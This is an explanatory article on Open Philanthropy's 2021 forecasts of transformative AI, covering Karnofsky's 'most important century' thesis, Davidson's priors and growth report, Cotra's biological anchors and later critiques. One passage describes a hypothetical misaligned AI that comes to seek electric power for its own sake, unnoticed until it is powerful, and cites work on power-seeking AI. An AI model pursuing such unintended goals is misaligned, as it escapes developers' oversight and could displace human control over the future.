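# Open Philanthropy's worldview investigations in 2021: explosive growth and power-seeking AI

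## Open Philanthropy's questions and Karnofsky's "Most Important Century"

Open Philanthropy was an American grantmaking organisation, since renamed Coefficient Giving, that funded work on causes including malaria prevention, farm animal welfare and the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). In 2020 and 2021 its researchers published several long reports on when AI might transform the world, how far it might speed up economic growth and whether humans might lose control of it. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the organisation, drew on these reports in his blog series "The Most Important Century", published mainly between July and September 2021. He argued that the 21st century could be the most important ever for humanity, because people may build AI this century that takes over the work of science.

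*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson 2021), by Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than the human would cost. Transformative AI is defined more loosely, as AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. A system that was brilliant at research but very poor at many other tasks might do that without being an AGI. An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential or drastically reduces it. Extinction would qualify, as would a future in which people survived but had permanently lost any say over what happened to them.

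### Why a grantmaker needed a forecast

Open Philanthropy used the word "worldview" for a set of highly debatable beliefs that favour a certain kind of giving. A donor who expects powerful AI within a few decades will fund different things from one who expects it in five hundred years, and no trial can settle which is right. The answer affected how Open Philanthropy would spend a lot of money. In *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022*, Karnofsky and Alexander Berger, who had become co-chief executive alongside him in June 2021, reported over $400 million in recommended grants for 2021 and hoped to triple the yearly figure by 2025. They had also announced $300 million of support for charities picked by GiveWell, which looks for well-evidenced ways to help the world's poor. In *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020*, Karnofsky thought it reasonably likely that more than half of all available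 capital would go to improving civilisation's long-run prospects, and called research on worldviews crucial to deciding how to divide the money.

Luke Muehlhauser, another researcher at the organisation, gave a second reason in *Tips for conducting worldview investigations*. People trying to reduce AI risk disagreed so much about the basic situation that they could not tell which intermediate goals would reduce the risk and which would increase it. A grant based on a mistaken view could therefore do harm as well as waste money.

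For each investigation in the project, called Worldview Investigations, Open Philanthropy picked a belief that its choice of causes depended on, such as the belief that transformative AI had a nontrivial chance of arriving by 2036. A researcher then examined the case for and against it at length and wrote up the result so that outsiders could criticize it. Karnofsky considered it a major benefit if the criticism changed Open Philanthropy's mind. The work went more slowly than he had hoped. The questions spanned several academic fields but didn't fit the methods of any of them, so each analyst had to read several literatures without becoming an expert in one. The team eventually dropped its other questions about AI to concentrate on timing.

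Outside specialists reviewed most of the reports. Karnofsky's *AI Timelines* lists machine learning researchers as reviewers of Ajeya Cotra's report on when transformative AI might become affordable, economists for Davidson's report on growth, and academics who study uncertainty and probability for Davidson's report on AGI. Some reviewers disagreed significantly with the reports, but Karnofsky did not think any had found a report to contradict a clear consensus. Two pieces he relied on, David Roodman's model of economic history and a study of past AI forecasts, had no outside review. Open Philanthropy employed the authors and commissioned the reviewers, so this was a weaker check than review by an independent journal, though a far stronger one than most foundations apply to their own beliefs.

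The estimates are the views of the individuals who signed them, not of Open Philanthropy. Davidson calls the main result "my central estimate", describes the probabilities as reasonable degrees of belief and invites readers to use their own inputs. Karnofsky also said he was "speaking only for my own views" when he judged how well the thesis had stood up to review.

By early 2021, Open Philanthropy had released Cotra's draft, Roodman's model and a report by Joe Carlsmith on how much computing power it would take to match a human brain, as Karnofsky records in *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021*. Davidson's report on semi-informative priors, which estimates when AGI might arrive using very little information about AI itself, came out on March 25. Carlsmith's draft report on power-seeking AI followed in April, and Davidson's report on explosive growth in June. Karnofsky's series began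 in July, with *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* appearing on August 10 and *AI timelines* on September 7. In December, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, published an attack on Cotra's method.

### Growth that cannot last

Karnofsky's argument starts from economic growth. The world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for as long as anyone alive can remember, and most people expect that to continue. In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky works out what would happen if it did.

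Take growth of 2% a year. The economy then doubles about every 35 years. After 8,200 years it has doubled some 234 times, and its size relative to today is

1.02⁸²⁰⁰ ≈ 3 × 10⁷⁰.

Now count the atoms. The highest estimate Karnofsky found for the mass of the Milky Way is 4.5 × 10¹² suns, at about 2 × 10³⁰ kilograms each. A hydrogen atom, the lightest kind, has a mass of about 1.67 × 10⁻²⁷ kilograms. If the whole galaxy were hydrogen, which makes the count as large as it can be, it would contain

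(4.5 × 10¹² × 2 × 10³⁰) ÷ (1.67 × 10⁻²⁷) ≈ 5.4 × 10⁶⁹ atoms.

Each atom would have to support five or six economies the size of today's world economy. People couldn't bring in more matter from elsewhere, because even light travels only 8,200 light-years in that time and the galaxy is far bigger. Faster growth would reach the limit sooner, within about 250 years if the economy doubled every year and within 20 if it doubled every month.

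In *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, Karnofsky takes up the obvious objection that economic value is not made of atoms. A better song or medicine may use no more matter than a worse one, so quality of life might keep rising forever. In the original post, Karnofsky grants that one can imagine several present-day civilisations' worth of value per atom, and he does not claim that physics forbids it, but he says it would need a transformation of human life far beyond anything in history. This reply works because, even if the objection is right, the future would be just as strange as the one Karnofsky predicts.

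The arithmetic gives much less reason to single out the present century. It allows about eighty more centuries of growth at the current rate, and growth could fade out at any point during them. Karnofsky lists stagnation as one of three possible endings, along with collapse and a further explosion. His case that an explosion could come soon depends on the longer record, in which growth has mostly sped up over thousands of years. Roodman fitted a curve to that record, and the curve reaches explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. Karnofsky warns against treating those dates as a forecast because the model fits the industrial revolution badly.

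### Automated science and what comes after it

*The "most important century" blog post series*, the summary on Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, says growth stopped accelerating about two centuries ago because a feedback loop broke. For most of history, more food led to more people, who had more ideas, which led to more food. Then birth rates fell as countries grew rich. Extra resources now made people wealthier without increasing the population, so new ideas no longer led to more people who could have further ideas.

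AI could restore the feedback loop between resources and ideas. In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, Karnofsky uses the name PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement) for any AI system, or collection of systems, that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. Such systems could copy themselves, run at different speeds and look for cheaper ways to make more of their kind. More resources would allow for more AI researchers, whose ideas would produce more resources. Karnofsky says computers in 2021 did not have this effect because humans still had to do some of the steps and the number of humans grows slowly.

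Karnofsky sketched how ordinary machine learning might automate research. Developers could train separate systems to write papers, to judge whether a paper is original or contains errors, and to design experiments, using human scientists' work as training data. The judging systems would help train the writing systems, and "manager" systems would assign tasks. He expected many commercial systems whose combined abilities would one day cover all of research, rather than a single grand project.

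Davidson's report on explosive growth bears on this step more than any other, but it supports Karnofsky less firmly than a quick reading of the series might suggest. Davidson found that economics gives no good reason to rule out transformative AI this century, and that on one plausible economic view sufficiently advanced AI would cause explosive growth, but he also found stagnation plausible. The report therefore removes an obstacle to Karnofsky's claim without establishing it. A sceptic can accept that machines will eventually do all of science and still expect them to take over the last tenth of the work slowly, over decades of ordinary growth. Karnofsky has replied that beyond some degree of automation progress would become dramatically faster than ever, though he admits that the series does not tightly prove this.

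Fast science matters to Karnofsky's argument because of what it might produce. His main example is digital people, who would be fully conscious but made of software. They would live in virtual environments, and a computer could copy, speed up or reset them. They might live without disease or poverty, but they might equally live under rulers who had used control of the virtual environment to make their own power permanent. Either way, their civilisation could spread through the galaxy and last a very long time, so the choices that shape its beginning could matter for as long as it exists.

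The other possibility is misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues objectives its makers did not intend. Developers train modern systems by trial and error and cannot tell from the code what aims result. Karnofsky imagines a system that receives a positive training signal whenever its work happens to give it control of more electric power. It comes to pursue electricity for its own sake, and nobody notices the difference until the system is powerful. If AI were misaligned in this way, the lasting civilisation would follow the machines' goals rather than people's. For a fuller argument, Karnofsky cites Carlsmith's draft, among other works.

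### The probabilities

*The Most Important Century*, Karnofsky's roadmap to the series, gives the title phrase two meanings. The first is that this century brings the change to a world in which humans as we know them are no longer the main force in events. The second adds that whatever replaces them can build a stable civilisation that spans the galaxy and lasts for billions of years.

In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky gives transformative AI more than a 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. If it comes, he puts at least a 50% chance on the first meaning coming true soon afterwards, and if that happens, at least 50% on the second. Starting from the two-thirds figure, multiplying by 50% at each step gives about 33% for the first meaning and about 17% for both. Karnofsky summarizes this as a 15–30% probability that "most important century" is true in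 at least one of its two meanings.

Karnofsky bases his timing estimates on three main sources, which he compares in *AI Timelines*: a survey of AI researchers; Cotra's "biological anchors", which relate the computing needs of AI to quantities from biology; and Davidson's priors.

| Estimate | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, transformative AI | more than 10% | about 50% | about 67% |
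| Survey of AI researchers, human-level AI | about 20% | about 50% | about 70% |
| Cotra, transformative AI | more than 10% | about 50% (by 2055) | about 80% |
| Davidson, AGI | 8% | 13% | 20% |

Karnofsky's figures are close to the survey's and Cotra's, but neither supports them very strongly. A minority of the survey's respondents answered slightly different wordings of the question and gave much later dates. Karnofsky took this and other signs to mean that the researchers had not thought hard about the question.

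Davidson's estimates are meant as a starting point, before anyone looks at the details of AI. Karnofsky describes them as lower than his own, "but not much lower". That is fair for 2036 but generous for 2100, when Davidson's estimate is 20% and Karnofsky's is two-thirds. To close that gap, the detailed evidence about AI has to multiply the odds by eight, from one to four up to two to one. Part of the gap may come from the different targets, since transformative AI could arrive without full AGI, but justifying the rest depends on Cotra's method.

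*Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* was written for a challenge in which readers looked for faults in influential work. It found Karnofsky's probabilities reasonable given the technical reports, and judged that credible experts had reviewed all but two of those reports. This checks whether his conclusion follows from the reports, but it cannot show that the reports were right.

### Is this century special, and is the claim clear?

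The philosopher William MacAskill, in the essay *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?*, pressed an objection close to the one that Karnofsky calls his biggest reason for hesitating in the past. There are a great many centuries, and most of them cannot be the most important. Karnofsky restates the point in numbers. Humans have existed for somewhere between 500 and 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If the future is as long as the past, a century picked at random has between a 1-in-1,000 and a 1-in-100,000 chance of being the one that matters most. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, as Karnofsky thinks it might, the chance falls below one in ten million. (MacAskill's own version concerns the odds of being among the most influential people, more than the odds of living in a particular century.)

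Karnofsky replies that this century is not a random pick. If humanity has billions of years ahead of it, people alive now are among the very first, and early generations are well placed to have a large influence. If there is a 10% chance that a galaxy-wide civilisation starts expanding within the next hundred centuries, each of those centuries has about a 1-in-1,000 chance of being the one that launches it. He says his own estimate is still about a hundred times higher (the division gives 150 to 300). To close the gap, he points out that the economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history, and that serious work on AI is less than a century old.

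Critics answer that most of these facts only make the century feel remarkable. An unusual growth rate does not by itself raise the chance of transformative AI, and nobody has shown by how much it should. They also object to a passage in which Karnofsky treats galactic expansion starting this century and expansion starting in 100,000 years as the same "in the scheme of things". If the two are the same, the argument cannot be about this century in particular. The critics have the stronger case, except that the youth of AI research does bear directly on the question. When a field is young, the next few decades will contain a large share of all the effort put into it by the end of them. Davidson's priors rest on this idea. MacAskill's objection therefore greatly lowers the starting probability, and evidence about AI raises the estimate again.

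Other readers complained that the thesis was too loose to test. Karnofsky gives no scale for comparing the importance of two centuries. He first says that this one "could" be the most important and gives the probability only several posts later. The term "transformative AI" is also loose. The world economy not quite tripled during the industrial revolution, usually dated from 1760 to 1840, and it has grown by much more than that since 1940, with computers playing a large part. A critic may fairly ask whether ordinary software already qualifies. The harshest version of the complaint is that the series is too vague to refute, and that calling its own thesis "wild" and "wacky" makes readers less likely to press doubts that it should answer with arguments.

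Karnofsky has conceded that "transformative AI" is too vague a term to give to professional forecasters, but defended it because it points to something important and he had seen no better name. The two-part definition and the chain of conditional probabilities also partly answer the complaint about vagueness, since anyone can reject a particular step, substitute a lower probability and recalculate the result. The complaint still applies to forecasts for particular years. Without an agreed test for transformative AI, two people could look at the same world in 2036 and disagree about whether the event given a 10% chance had happened.

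Another worry is that a small group of like-minded people had talked themselves into a flattering view of their place in history. Karnofsky agrees that the discussion was too small, homogeneous and insular, and on Cold Takes he credits much of his thinking to a handful of people, including Dario Amodei, who now heads the AI company Anthropic. But he doesn't think this is a reason to wait for a mature field of experts. He compares the situation to early 2020, when anyone who looked could already see the case for expecting a pandemic, and argues that publishing the thesis widely was the best way to find people who could refute it. This is a persuasive reason to investigate the thesis and fund more research, but it doesn't make the thesis more likely to be true.

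Karnofsky kept using the phrase after the series ended, in posts on what governments and others could do to help the century go well. He left Open Philanthropy in April 2024.

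## Davidson's and Cotra's estimates of when AGI might arrive

Karnofsky based his dates for transformative AI partly on the work of two colleagues. Ajeya Cotra modelled in detail the computing power that such a system might need. Tom Davidson asked what a person who knew almost nothing about AI could reasonably believe. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth launched AI as a field. Once a year this person hears how much effort has gone into the research and whether anyone has built AGI. Davidson asks what probability they should give, in 2021, to AGI being built by the end of 2036.

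### Laplace's rule

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace posed a similar puzzle. He asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if someone has seen it rise on each of N days and knows nothing else about the universe. Laplace treated each day as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and initially assumed that every value of that chance between 0 and 1 was equally likely. This gives a probability of (N + 1)/(N + 2), as if the observer had also seen one extra day with a sunrise and one day without.

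Each year of AGI research counts as a trial, and every trial so far has failed. After 64 failures, the rule gives a 1/66 chance of success in the next year. The chance that the next 16 years all fail too is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81, so the rule gives a 16/81, or about 20%, chance of AGI by 2036.

If applied in 1956, the same rule gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% within ten years, although ambitious research projects almost never succeed that fast. Only past failures lower the rule's estimate, so it is still too optimistic in 2020. The estimate also depends on an arbitrary choice of trial length. The chance of success in the first decade is 83% if a trial lasts two years and 99% if it lasts a month.

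### A less optimistic starting point

Davidson keeps Laplace's way of counting but lets the user choose four inputs. The most important is the first-trial probability, the chance of success in the first unit of effort, which Laplace's rule fixes at one half. Another is the number of "virtual successes", which controls how slowly the estimate changes with new evidence. If the first-trial probability is 1/100 and 50 years of failure follow, the yearly chance of success falls to 1/150 with one virtual success, 1/105 with ten, and 1/600 with a tenth of one. Davidson finds the fall to 1/150 the most reasonable and uses one virtual success for most of the work. The other two inputs are the date at which counting starts, normally 1956, and what counts as a trial.

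With one virtual success the arithmetic is simple. If the first-trial probability is 1/X and n trials have failed, the next trial succeeds with probability 1/(X + n). Multiplying the chances of failure over the next m trials cancels nearly every term, so the chance of at least one success is

m / (X + n + m − 1).

Laplace's rule is the case X = 2. Davidson prefers X = 300, which gives 16/(300 + 64 + 16 − 1) = 16/379, or about 4%.

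The figure of 300 comes from comparing AGI with other difficult goals. Davidson lists eleven large scientific and technological achievements, which took a median of 75 years, and argues that a serious field deserves a fair chance of reaching a central goal within a century. A first-trial probability of 1/300 makes that chance 25%. Other comparisons set upper limits. If only two developments in history have changed work and society as much as AGI would, the yearly chance should be below about 1/130. Famous mathematical conjectures, which have the best data but resemble AGI least, have about a 1/170 chance of being resolved in any given year. Davidson calls all these arguments fairly weak and accepts any first-trial probability from 1/1000 to 1/100, which puts the probability of AGI by 2036 between 1.5% and 9%. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), an illustrated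 guide to the model, points out that the result depends very heavily on the choice of comparisons.

With no failures before 2020, the formula would give 16/315, or 5.1%, so 64 years without AGI lower the estimate by less than one percentage point. The effect is small because a few decades of failure are weak evidence to someone who already expected AGI to take centuries. Moving the start back to 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to automate their work, cuts the estimate to 0.2% if every year counts equally. Davidson gives ancient years less weight because technology advanced very slowly then, which brings the estimate back up to about 3%.

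### Counting researchers and computers

Calendar years may be a poor measure of effort, since the AI field was far larger in 2020 than in 1960. Davidson therefore tries defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years ever spent on AI. He assumes that the 1/300 figure suits a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research between 1930 and 2014. Judging by published papers, AI research was growing at about 11% a year, which means roughly two and a half times as many trials a year as in a field growing at 4.3%. Its 64 years then count as about 159 years at the slower rate, and the next 16 as about 40. The formula gives a probability of 40/498, or 8%.

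A trial can also be a 1% increase in the largest amount of computing power used to train a single AI system. The price of computing had fallen by a factor of a hundred billion since 1956, and Davidson expected another hundredfold fall by 2036. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and he considered budgets for 2036 of $100 million and $100 billion. With either budget, a great many trials would take place in the 16 years to 2036.

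To estimate how likely each increase in computing power was to produce AGI, Davidson first judged that doubling all past research was worth about five doublings of computing power. This put the overall probability of AGI at about 10%. He also used estimates from biology, such as the computation a human brain performs in its first 30 years (about 10²⁴ operations) and the computation all animal nervous systems performed over the course of evolution (about 10⁴¹). The evolutionary version starts counting only when developers first used 10²¹ operations on one system, so it includes few past failures. Giving this version half the weight raised the overall probability to 15%.

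| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more computing power | 2% | 15% | 25% |

For his final estimate, Davidson gave each definition a weight of 30% and put the remaining 10% on AGI being impossible. He then moved weight away from the versions that had given the highest probability of AGI before 2020. The result is 8% by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%, and 20% by 2100, with a range of 5% to 35%. The bottom of the range combines a first-trial probability of 1/1000 with no weight on computing power. The top combines a first-trial probability of 1/100 with a late start date and the $100 billion budget. Davidson acknowledges that he set the weights by intuition.

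### Does it make sense to speak of trials?

Readers on the forum LessWrong, commenting on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, argued over whether the model means anything. One called any conclusion drawn from it "worthless". This critic argued that if every trial has the same chance of success, failed research does nothing to help later attempts, whereas real inventions depend on earlier ones. Ancient Greek inventors could not have made an electric light bulb in hundreds of years of trying. The chance stayed at zero until people understood electricity and had the right materials, and then it rose steeply. Another reader replied that Thomas Edison found a working filament by testing thousands of materials, much like someone buying lottery tickets. The critic answered that Edison's work came late in a long process, about 40 years after the first patent for such a bulb.

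Davidson replies to this kind of objection in Appendix 12 by dropping the trials altogether. He argues that the model's role is to supply a probability distribution over the total effort AGI might take. With one virtual success, the probability that AGI arrives at exactly the nth unit of effort is close to β/(β + n)², where β = X − 1. A person can adopt that curve without believing in trials. He claims that any other reasonable curve would change the estimate for 2036 by less than a factor of two, provided it reflects the same views about how hard AGI is, how much to learn from failure and how fast effort will grow.

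Davidson tested this with models in which AGI needs several separate breakthroughs, which makes success very unlikely in the early years, as the critic wanted. With the chance of AGI within the first century of research fixed at 25%, the estimate for 2036 rose from 4.2% with one breakthrough to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred. When the breakthroughs had to come one after another, the yearly chances of AGI still agreed within a factor of about two after 50 years.

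This answers the complaint about the shape of the curve well, although Davidson admits that the argument is not conclusive. It doesn't answer the critic's deeper point. The models give similar results because none of them contains any information about how many steps remain, and their assumptions allow the next step to be the last. An engineer in 1870, by contrast, could have seen from the existing bulbs that a good one was close.

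The model leaves out evidence of progress short of AGI, which was most of the useful evidence by 2026. If 2021 to 2026 count as six more failures, the calendar-year estimate for the ten years to the end of 2036 falls to 10/(300 + 70 + 10 − 1) = 10/379, or about 2.6%. It would fall by the same amount if AI had made no progress in those years. In the version based on computing power, faster growth in computing even adds to the number of failures. Davidson made a similar calculation, assuming no AGI by 2025, and his central estimate dropped from 8% to 4.6%.

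### Biological anchors

Cotra's method, set out in a 2020 draft, uses much more of that evidence. It first estimates how much computing power it would take to train a transformative AI system, using "anchors" from biology that range from the computation one brain performs in a lifetime to the computation performed over all of evolution. It then projects how fast computing will get cheaper, how much developers will spend on a single system, and how quickly better algorithms will reduce the computing needed. Transformative AI becomes affordable when a developer can buy enough computing power to train it. Because the amount required is so uncertain, Cotra averaged over the anchors, and the resulting median date was in the early 2050s.

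Cotra's 80% by 2100 is compatible with Davidson's 20%, because his figure is only a starting point and he names her work as one of the things that should change it. In Cotra's model, if computing power keeps growing through the century, it eventually passes even very high estimates of what AGI requires, while Davidson's model has no such threshold. The two estimates are not fully independent, though, because a quarter of the initial weight in Davidson's central estimate rests on biological figures, including Cotra's number for evolution. Most of the difference between 20% and 80% therefore depends on whether the biological anchors are reliable enough to support Cotra's estimate.

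### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky thought biological comparisons were no use for estimating when AGI would arrive. His December 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, begins with an imaginary argument with the roboticist Hans Moravec. In 1988 Moravec had estimated from the workings of the retina that a human brain performs about 10¹³ operations a second. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010, and strong AI to follow. Supercomputers reached it in 2008, but strong AI did not follow.

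Yudkowsky thinks the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI requires at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot the first on a graph, but the second is hard to measure and we know almost nothing about the third. He compares this to a joke law under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were true, nobody could work out the date of the disaster without knowing today's minimum.

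He also gives reasons to expect brain-based estimates of the computing power required to be too high. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, so a brain has to do in parallel what a chip can do more efficiently in sequence. The brain also uses something like half a million times more energy than physics requires for its computation. A builder who understood intelligence well could therefore manage with less computing power than a brain uses, and a forecast that assumed otherwise would give too late a date. But Moravec's date was too early, because sufficient computing power arrived before the necessary knowledge. The example is therefore much better evidence for Yudkowsky's claim that such figures cannot date AGI than for his claim that they give dates that are too late.

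Karnofsky replied that same month that the method was useful for bounding the date, but that he didn't expect it to pinpoint one. On this reading, Cotra estimated when developers could reach transformative AI largely by brute force, with methods not very different from existing ones, and it will arrive sooner if someone finds a cleverer way. This is a good answer to the charge that the estimates err late, since such a bound is meant to be late. It is a less convincing answer to the example of Moravec, because the bound only holds if brute force is enough. The bound is also little help with the next fifteen years, which matter most to a grantmaker, yet Karnofsky had used Cotra's figures for 2036 as well as for 2100.

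### What happened to the inputs

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on Astral Codex Ten in February 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander compared Cotra's forecast with what had happened since. He found that most of the assumptions had held up and that her median was probably about twenty years too late. The key quantity is effective computing power, the amount of computing available multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Cotra and Davidson had assumed that it would grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it had grown about 10.7-fold. A trillion-fold increase takes nearly 22 years at the slower rate and less than 12 at the faster one.

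Alexander took these figures from a report card that John Crox published in 2025, and Crox took the growth rates from the research group Epoch AI. Crox was grading a later model of Davidson's, from 2023, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043 by adding the possibility that AI would speed up AI research. With Epoch's growth rates instead of the original ones, the model gave a median of 2030.

Most of the error came from algorithms. Epoch's 10.7 is the product of 3.6-fold growth in computing power and 3.0-fold improvement in algorithms, while Cotra had assumed that algorithms would improve by only about 30% a year. Her main source was a study of image-recognition programs, in which the computing needed to match a 2012 system fell 44-fold in seven years, an improvement of about 72% a year. She then lowered the rate because researchers can improve faster on a narrow benchmark than on a broad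 goal. Later research suggested instead that progress is slow on easy tasks, where people have already found most of the savings, and much faster at the frontier. Cotra had written that she spent less time on this part of the model than on any of the other three. Davidson used the same 44-fold figure when he compared research with computing.

Alexander credits Yudkowsky with seeing that the forecast was too late, but Yudkowsky had also expected a new paradigm to invalidate the calculation, and none had been needed by early 2026. The closest candidate was a jump in about 2024, when developers began letting models compute for longer before answering, but Alexander judges it too small to count. Progress came mainly from larger data centres and steadily better algorithms, as Cotra had assumed. Karnofsky's reply also still holds, though an early arrival could hardly have refuted it, since a latest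 likely date is compatible with any earlier one.

Alexander's retrospective tests the inputs much better than the anchors. Nobody had built AGI when he wrote it, so the 2030 date comes from a corrected model, and the amount of computing AGI requires, which Yudkowsky said nobody knew, is still unknown. Alexander can't tell whether the average of the anchors was reasonable because of good design or luck.

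Cotra's stated uncertainty was also too narrow. According to Alexander, her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the 2026 consensus among the people he follows. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous behaviour, had warned that the model was overconfident because it used single values instead of ranges for the rate of algorithmic progress and the price of computing. Cotra moved her own median to 2040 in 2022. Yudkowsky was harsher in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (December 2025), which asked readers to check his belief that Open Philanthropy's bad timelines had controlled funding and crowded out saner views. The growth figures support his criticism of the timelines but don't show where the money went.

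### Forecasts in 2026

Forecasters still disagreed by decades in 2026. In February, Alexander wrote that most of the discussion was about dates between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and that later dates came mainly from people who expect the current approach to AI to fail.

One open question was how long a task an AI must be able to handle on its own. Alexander, citing measurements by the research group METR, wrote that existing systems could do most tasks that take a person seconds, were progressing through tasks that take hours, and had nearly reached tasks that take a full day. The AI Futures team, a group of forecasters, guessed that AI would need to manage tasks of a few weeks to a few months before it could greatly speed up its own improvement. Cotra's anchors covered tasks from seconds to years. Alexander wrote that keeping only a middle anchor, a human brain working on tasks of hours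 to days, barely changes her result.

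## Whether AI could make the economy grow by 30% a year

Cotra forecast AI that would make the world economy grow by about 20–30% a year, roughly ten times the current rate. If economists had good reason to expect growth to stay near 3%, they would also have good reason to reject this forecast. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) looked for such a reason. He defined explosive growth as growth of more than 30% a year in gross world product (GWP), the total yearly output of the world economy, and asked how likely it was by 2100.

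An economy growing by 30% a year would double every two to three years instead of every 20 to 30. Britain and the United States took about 70 years to electrify their factories and homes. Davidson points out in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021) that a change of that size would take about seven years if growth were ten times as fast.

### Two records of growth

Economic history supports two very different forecasts. Output per person in the United States, which economists usually take to represent the leading economies, has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. If that trend continues, there will be no explosive growth by 2100. But growth in world output has sped up over the past 10,000 years. The growth rate took about 6,000 years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, then only a few hundred years to reach 3%. If that pattern continued, the rise to 30% would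 take a few decades.

Roodman's 2020 model of the longer record gives a median date of 2043 for the first year of explosive growth, with an 80% range of 2034 to 2065. But models of this kind imply that the world economy should already be growing at about 7% a year, when it had been growing at about 3.5%. Davidson built a version that starts from the actual rate, which delays explosive growth by about 40 years, and he trusted it more than Roodman's. The ancient figures are also very uncertain. Growth may have been roughly constant from 5000 BC to AD 1500, in which case much of the smooth acceleration disappears.

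Neither record settles the matter, because both show how fast the economy grew but not why. Davidson therefore asked what had made growth speed up and whether the same cause could do so again.

### Why growth sped up and then stopped

Davidson's explanation relies on a difference between ideas and other inputs to production. Two factories can't use the same machine at the same time, but any number of factories can use the same design for a solar panel. If a country doubles its workers and machines but keeps its technology the same, it can copy every factory and double its output. If it also doubles its level of technology, each factory becomes more productive, so output more than doubles. Economists call this increasing returns to scale.

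Increasing returns make growth accelerate only if the inputs themselves grow when output grows. Davidson calls such inputs accumulable. Machines are accumulable because people can use part of what they produce to make more of them. For most of history people were accumulable too, because of the loop Karnofsky described, in which more food led to more people, more people led to more ideas, and more ideas led to more food. In Davidson's example, every 100 new ideas allow the population to double. A small population might need 3,000 years to come up with 100 ideas. As it grows, the next 100 might take only 1,000 years, and a later 100 only 300.

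Davidson dates the break in this loop to about 1880, when birth rates in the richer countries began to fall. Growth in the leading economies stopped accelerating soon afterwards, as the theory predicts. Davidson also cites a test by the economist Michael Kremer, who compared five regions that had been cut off from one another for about 10,000 years. The more people a region had at the start, the more advanced its technology was by 1500. Five regions is a small sample, and most papers on the subject favour a different account, in which a change in production methods around the industrial revolution raised growth once, which gives less reason to expect AI to raise it again.

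The same theory gives a reason to expect growth to slow. Ideas seem to be getting harder to find, and rich countries have kept growing at 2% only by employing ever more researchers. Populations are now growing more slowly, so the number of researchers probably will too. Davidson's central estimate was a 40% chance that by 2100 the world economy would double only about every 50 years. He considered this stagnation more likely than explosive growth.

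### What AI would change

Giving people more laptops raises output until everyone who can use one has one. More machines add little when the number of workers stays the same. If AI systems could use the laptops as well as people do, this limit would disappear. Investment could then produce workers as well as equipment, so labour could again be accumulated.

The effect is easiest to see in a model where machines do all the work. Output is Y = AK, where K is the stock of capital, including computers and robots, and A is the output that a unit of capital produces in a year. If people invest a fraction s of output and a fraction δ of the capital wears out each year, then

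growth = A × s − δ.

The formula is Davidson's, but the following numbers are only an illustration. Suppose people invest 25% of output and 5% of capital wears out each year.

- **A = 1/3.** Capital takes three years to produce output equal to its own value. Growth is 1/3 × 25% − 5%, or about 3%.
- **A = 4/3.** Capital takes nine months to do so. Growth is 4/3 × 25% − 5%, or about 28%.

For growth to pass 30%, A has to exceed 1.4. Full automation is therefore not enough, because an economy run entirely by slow, expensive machines could grow at only 3%. The machines must also produce a lot for what they cost. If they do research as well, A keeps rising and growth accelerates until technology approaches its physical limits.

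Ideas are getting harder to find, but this doesn't necessarily rule out 30% growth. Davidson cites an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, based on 80 years of American data, which implies that each doubling of the level of technology multiplies the research effort needed for the same rate of progress by about 8.6. The number of human researchers can't grow that quickly for long, but the number of AI researchers might, because every increase in output would pay for more of them.

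### From more than 10% to about 30%

Davidson put the probability of explosive growth this century at more than 10%. He estimated a chance of over 30% that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time, and a chance of over one in three that it would then cause explosive growth. Multiplying these gives more than 10%.

His outline of the report's appendices, however, gives about 30%, and the blog post gives about 25%, which he calls "not stable". These figures are compatible with the 10% because it is a minimum, calculated from two other minimums. For example, a 60% chance of the AI arriving in time and a 50% chance of it causing explosive growth would give 30%.

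The answer depends heavily on when AGI arrives. Davidson's starting estimate of a 20% chance of AGI by 2100, multiplied by one third, gives about 7%, while Cotra's 80% gives 27%. In saying "more than 10%", Davidson therefore assumes that the detailed evidence about AI should raise his starting estimate considerably.

### Ben Jones's review

In *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, Ben Jones, one of the economists who reviewed the report, praised its balance but thought 30% growth very unlikely.

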